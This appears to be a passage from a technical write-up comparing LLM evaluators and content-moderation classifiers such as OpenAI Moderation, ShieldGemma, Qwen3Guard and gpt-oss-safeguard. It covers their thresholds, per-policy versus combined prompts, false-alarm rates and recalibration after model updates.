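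The clearest hint that the model matters comes from the evaluator for malformed responses. Its model changed from Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.4, while it still used a single run and the study lists no softening of its rubric. Its flags fell from 49 to 16, all 16 were correct, and it caught more of the severe failures. Stricter wording might explain the extra catches, but it would be unlikely to reduce the number of flags. However, this is only one evaluator, and its model was chosen using the test cases. The evaluator for mathematical errors improved even more on severe failures after the same switch, but its wording was also tightened the most.

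The study also lacks a general judge with the same softened rubrics. Its closest substitutes are five broad evaluators that check a response against many instructions at once, such as all those in a system prompt. The best version of each flagged between 2.2% and 20.7% of the benchmark, which was too many for deployment. The team now prefers to build a specific evaluator for each of the most important instructions. This supports giving judges narrow tasks, but the broad evaluators also had to read much longer inputs, and the instructions they checked changed from one conversation to the next.

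### How moderation models handle categories

Content-moderation models also have to tell many kinds of fault apart, and their designs differ. OpenAI's free moderation service checks 13 categories in one call. According to its guide, *Moderation*, each category gets a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1. The guide doesn't state the thresholds behind the flags, but developers can apply their own to the scores. An example in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* sets a threshold on the violence score. The wrapper described in Mozilla.ai's *OpenAI Moderation* instead applies one threshold to the highest score in any category, which is safe only if a given score means the same in all of them.

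The service's accuracy varies by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across thresholds and is 1 for a perfect ranking. Scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. All seven subcategories score below their parent categories. Harassment in general, for example, scores 0.832. Part of the gap may arise because subcategories have a smaller share of positive cases, which lowers this measure, but OpenAI does not give that share for each category.

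Google's ShieldGemma models check one policy per call. The model reads the text and a definition of one harm, and its score is the probability it gives to the word "Yes". For an overall verdict, *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes the highest score over all the harms, and it advises developers to adjust the filtering threshold for each use. The image version, ShieldGemma 2, works the same way, and the software described in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* pairs every image with every policy.

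Google's *ShieldGemma model card* compares ShieldGemma 2 with Gemma 3 4B, the general model it was trained from, and with GPT-4o mini, an old general model. The test has about 500 images for each policy. The table gives the share of acceptable images that each model flagged, calculated from the published precision, recall and share of violations.

| Model | Sexual content | Dangerous content | Violence |
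|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29% | 37% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16% | 61% | 11% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 8% | 9% | 10% |

The general models' false-alarm rates differ greatly between policies, even though the test scores each policy separately. ShieldGemma 2's rates are nearly equal, and it catches 90 to 92% of violations under all three policies. GPT-4o mini separates acceptable images from violations almost as well as ShieldGemma 2 on sexual content (a d' of about 2.5 against 2.7) and dangerous content (2.7 against 2.8), so its excess false alarms there come mainly from a low threshold for flagging images. Gemma 3 has a d' of only 1.3 on dangerous content, and training improved its discrimination. The comparison favours ShieldGemma 2, because Google made the test images with its own data pipeline. It also doesn't show that each harm needs its own model, since one trained model covers all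 three.

Calling a model separately for each class does not guarantee separate thresholds either. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) called one moderation model ten times for each social media post, once per harm label, and used the default threshold of 0.5 for every label. If several labels passed the threshold, it chose the one with the highest score.

### A middle label as a second threshold

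Qwen3Guard, a family of moderation models from Alibaba's Qwen team, adds the label "controversial" between "safe" and "unsafe" for content that some applications would allow and others would not. To create the label, the team split its training data in half and trained a strict and a loose model on each half by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half. Items on which the strict and loose models disagreed became controversial, so the label covers the region between the two models' thresholds.

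A developer can count controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 scores for both modes on seven sets of English prompts, three of which appear below.

| Qwen3Guard 8B | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 68.9 | 68.8 | 91.4 | 86.2 |
| Loose | 82.8 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 86.3 |
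| Better mode for each set | 82.8 | 81.3 | 91.4 | 90.0 |

Choosing the better mode for each dataset raises the average by almost four points over using one mode for all of them. The choice is made with hindsight, but it shows how much one judge can gain when its threshold matches the policy behind the labels. Without the middle label, the 4B version scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis. With it, the better mode for each dataset scored 80.9 and 90.9. These datasets differ in how strictly people labelled them, so the result applies to policies that a developer knows in advance. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" also means something different from "uncertain" in the citation benchmark, which depends on what the public record contains.

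### Several policies in one prompt

There is little evidence on whether combining policies makes a judge worse. In *Check for all the policies at once*, a thread on ShieldGemma's Hugging Face page, the user gaussfer reported that putting all the policies in one prompt didn't work. Google replied that the longer prompt can significantly degrade performance and that developers should check one policy at a time, but it gave no measurements.

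OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of open models that judge text against policies the developer writes, and they can take several policies in one prompt. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger model got 46.3% of cases right and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. A case counts as right only if the verdicts on all its policies are right. If errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 93% accuracy on each policy with ten policies per case, or about 86% with five. OpenAI publishes neither the number of policies nor the score with one policy at a time, so the effect of combining policies is unknown. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a page of course notes, reports that policies of 400 to 600 tokens seem to work best in early tests, although it puts the workable length at around 10,000.

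In a related experiment, *LPG* (2026) tested whether verdicts depend on the rule that a text violates. Judges read unsafe texts with a list of rules, then only the violated rules were deleted, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model specialised for this task, did so in only 36%. So a judge with many rules in its prompt may react to a general impression of harm rather than to the rule that applies. The experiment didn't compare a list of rules with one rule per call, so it cannot show that separate calls would help.

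The model in *AdaGuard* (2026) reads a list of policies in a single call and returns a separate verdict on each. It can limit written reasoning to the policies it predicts will be difficult. The comparison of rubric judges described earlier found that splitting a rubric into separate calls made little difference to the judges' errors.

### Running and maintaining many evaluators

A system that runs every evaluator on every case can't send a case to the wrong one, so the break-even calculation for routers does not apply. But it makes more calls and has more chances to raise a false alarm. If 21 evaluators each flag 1% of sound responses and err independently, they will flag 19% of sound responses at least once. Keeping that share to 1% requires an average false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per evaluator. On MagicSchool's benchmark, the share of responses with at least one flag fell from 84% to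 2.9%.

This design suits faults that can occur together. If a response is both shallow and full of praise, both flags are correct. But a citation has only one correct verdict, so if the specialists for "uncertain" and "fabricated" both return yes, the developer has to choose between them.

Some systems still need routing to save compute. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that in domains such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers select the relevant content, and a slower reasoning model then judges it against a detailed policy. The classifiers are set for high recall because content they miss never reaches the reasoning model.

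Evaluators need ongoing calibration because a model update can shift their thresholds overnight. When a vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's factual accuracy evaluator, the evaluator's pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to investigate to confirm that the responses had not become worse. Twelve of the current evaluators use Sonnet 4.5, so one change to that model could shift all twelve by different amounts. A general judge has the same risk. Spreading evaluators over several models limits the damage from any one update but means more updates to check.

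A fixed set of old responses helps distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the product. If the pass rate also falls on these old responses, the judge is the cause. Rechecking all 21 evaluators on MagicSchool's benchmark takes about 52,000 verdicts, and people then have to review the flags. Rohlfs and colleagues considered using a panel of different models for each evaluator, but decided the gain did not justify managing so many combinations. Repeated runs of one model were easier to carry over to new versions.

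OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading its moderation model, and that rules based on category scores may need recalibration. OpenAI's technical reference, *Moderations*, lists a dated version of the model alongside the latest one. A developer who chooses the dated version should get stable scores while OpenAI supports it, but misses any improvements and has to recalibrate every category when switching.
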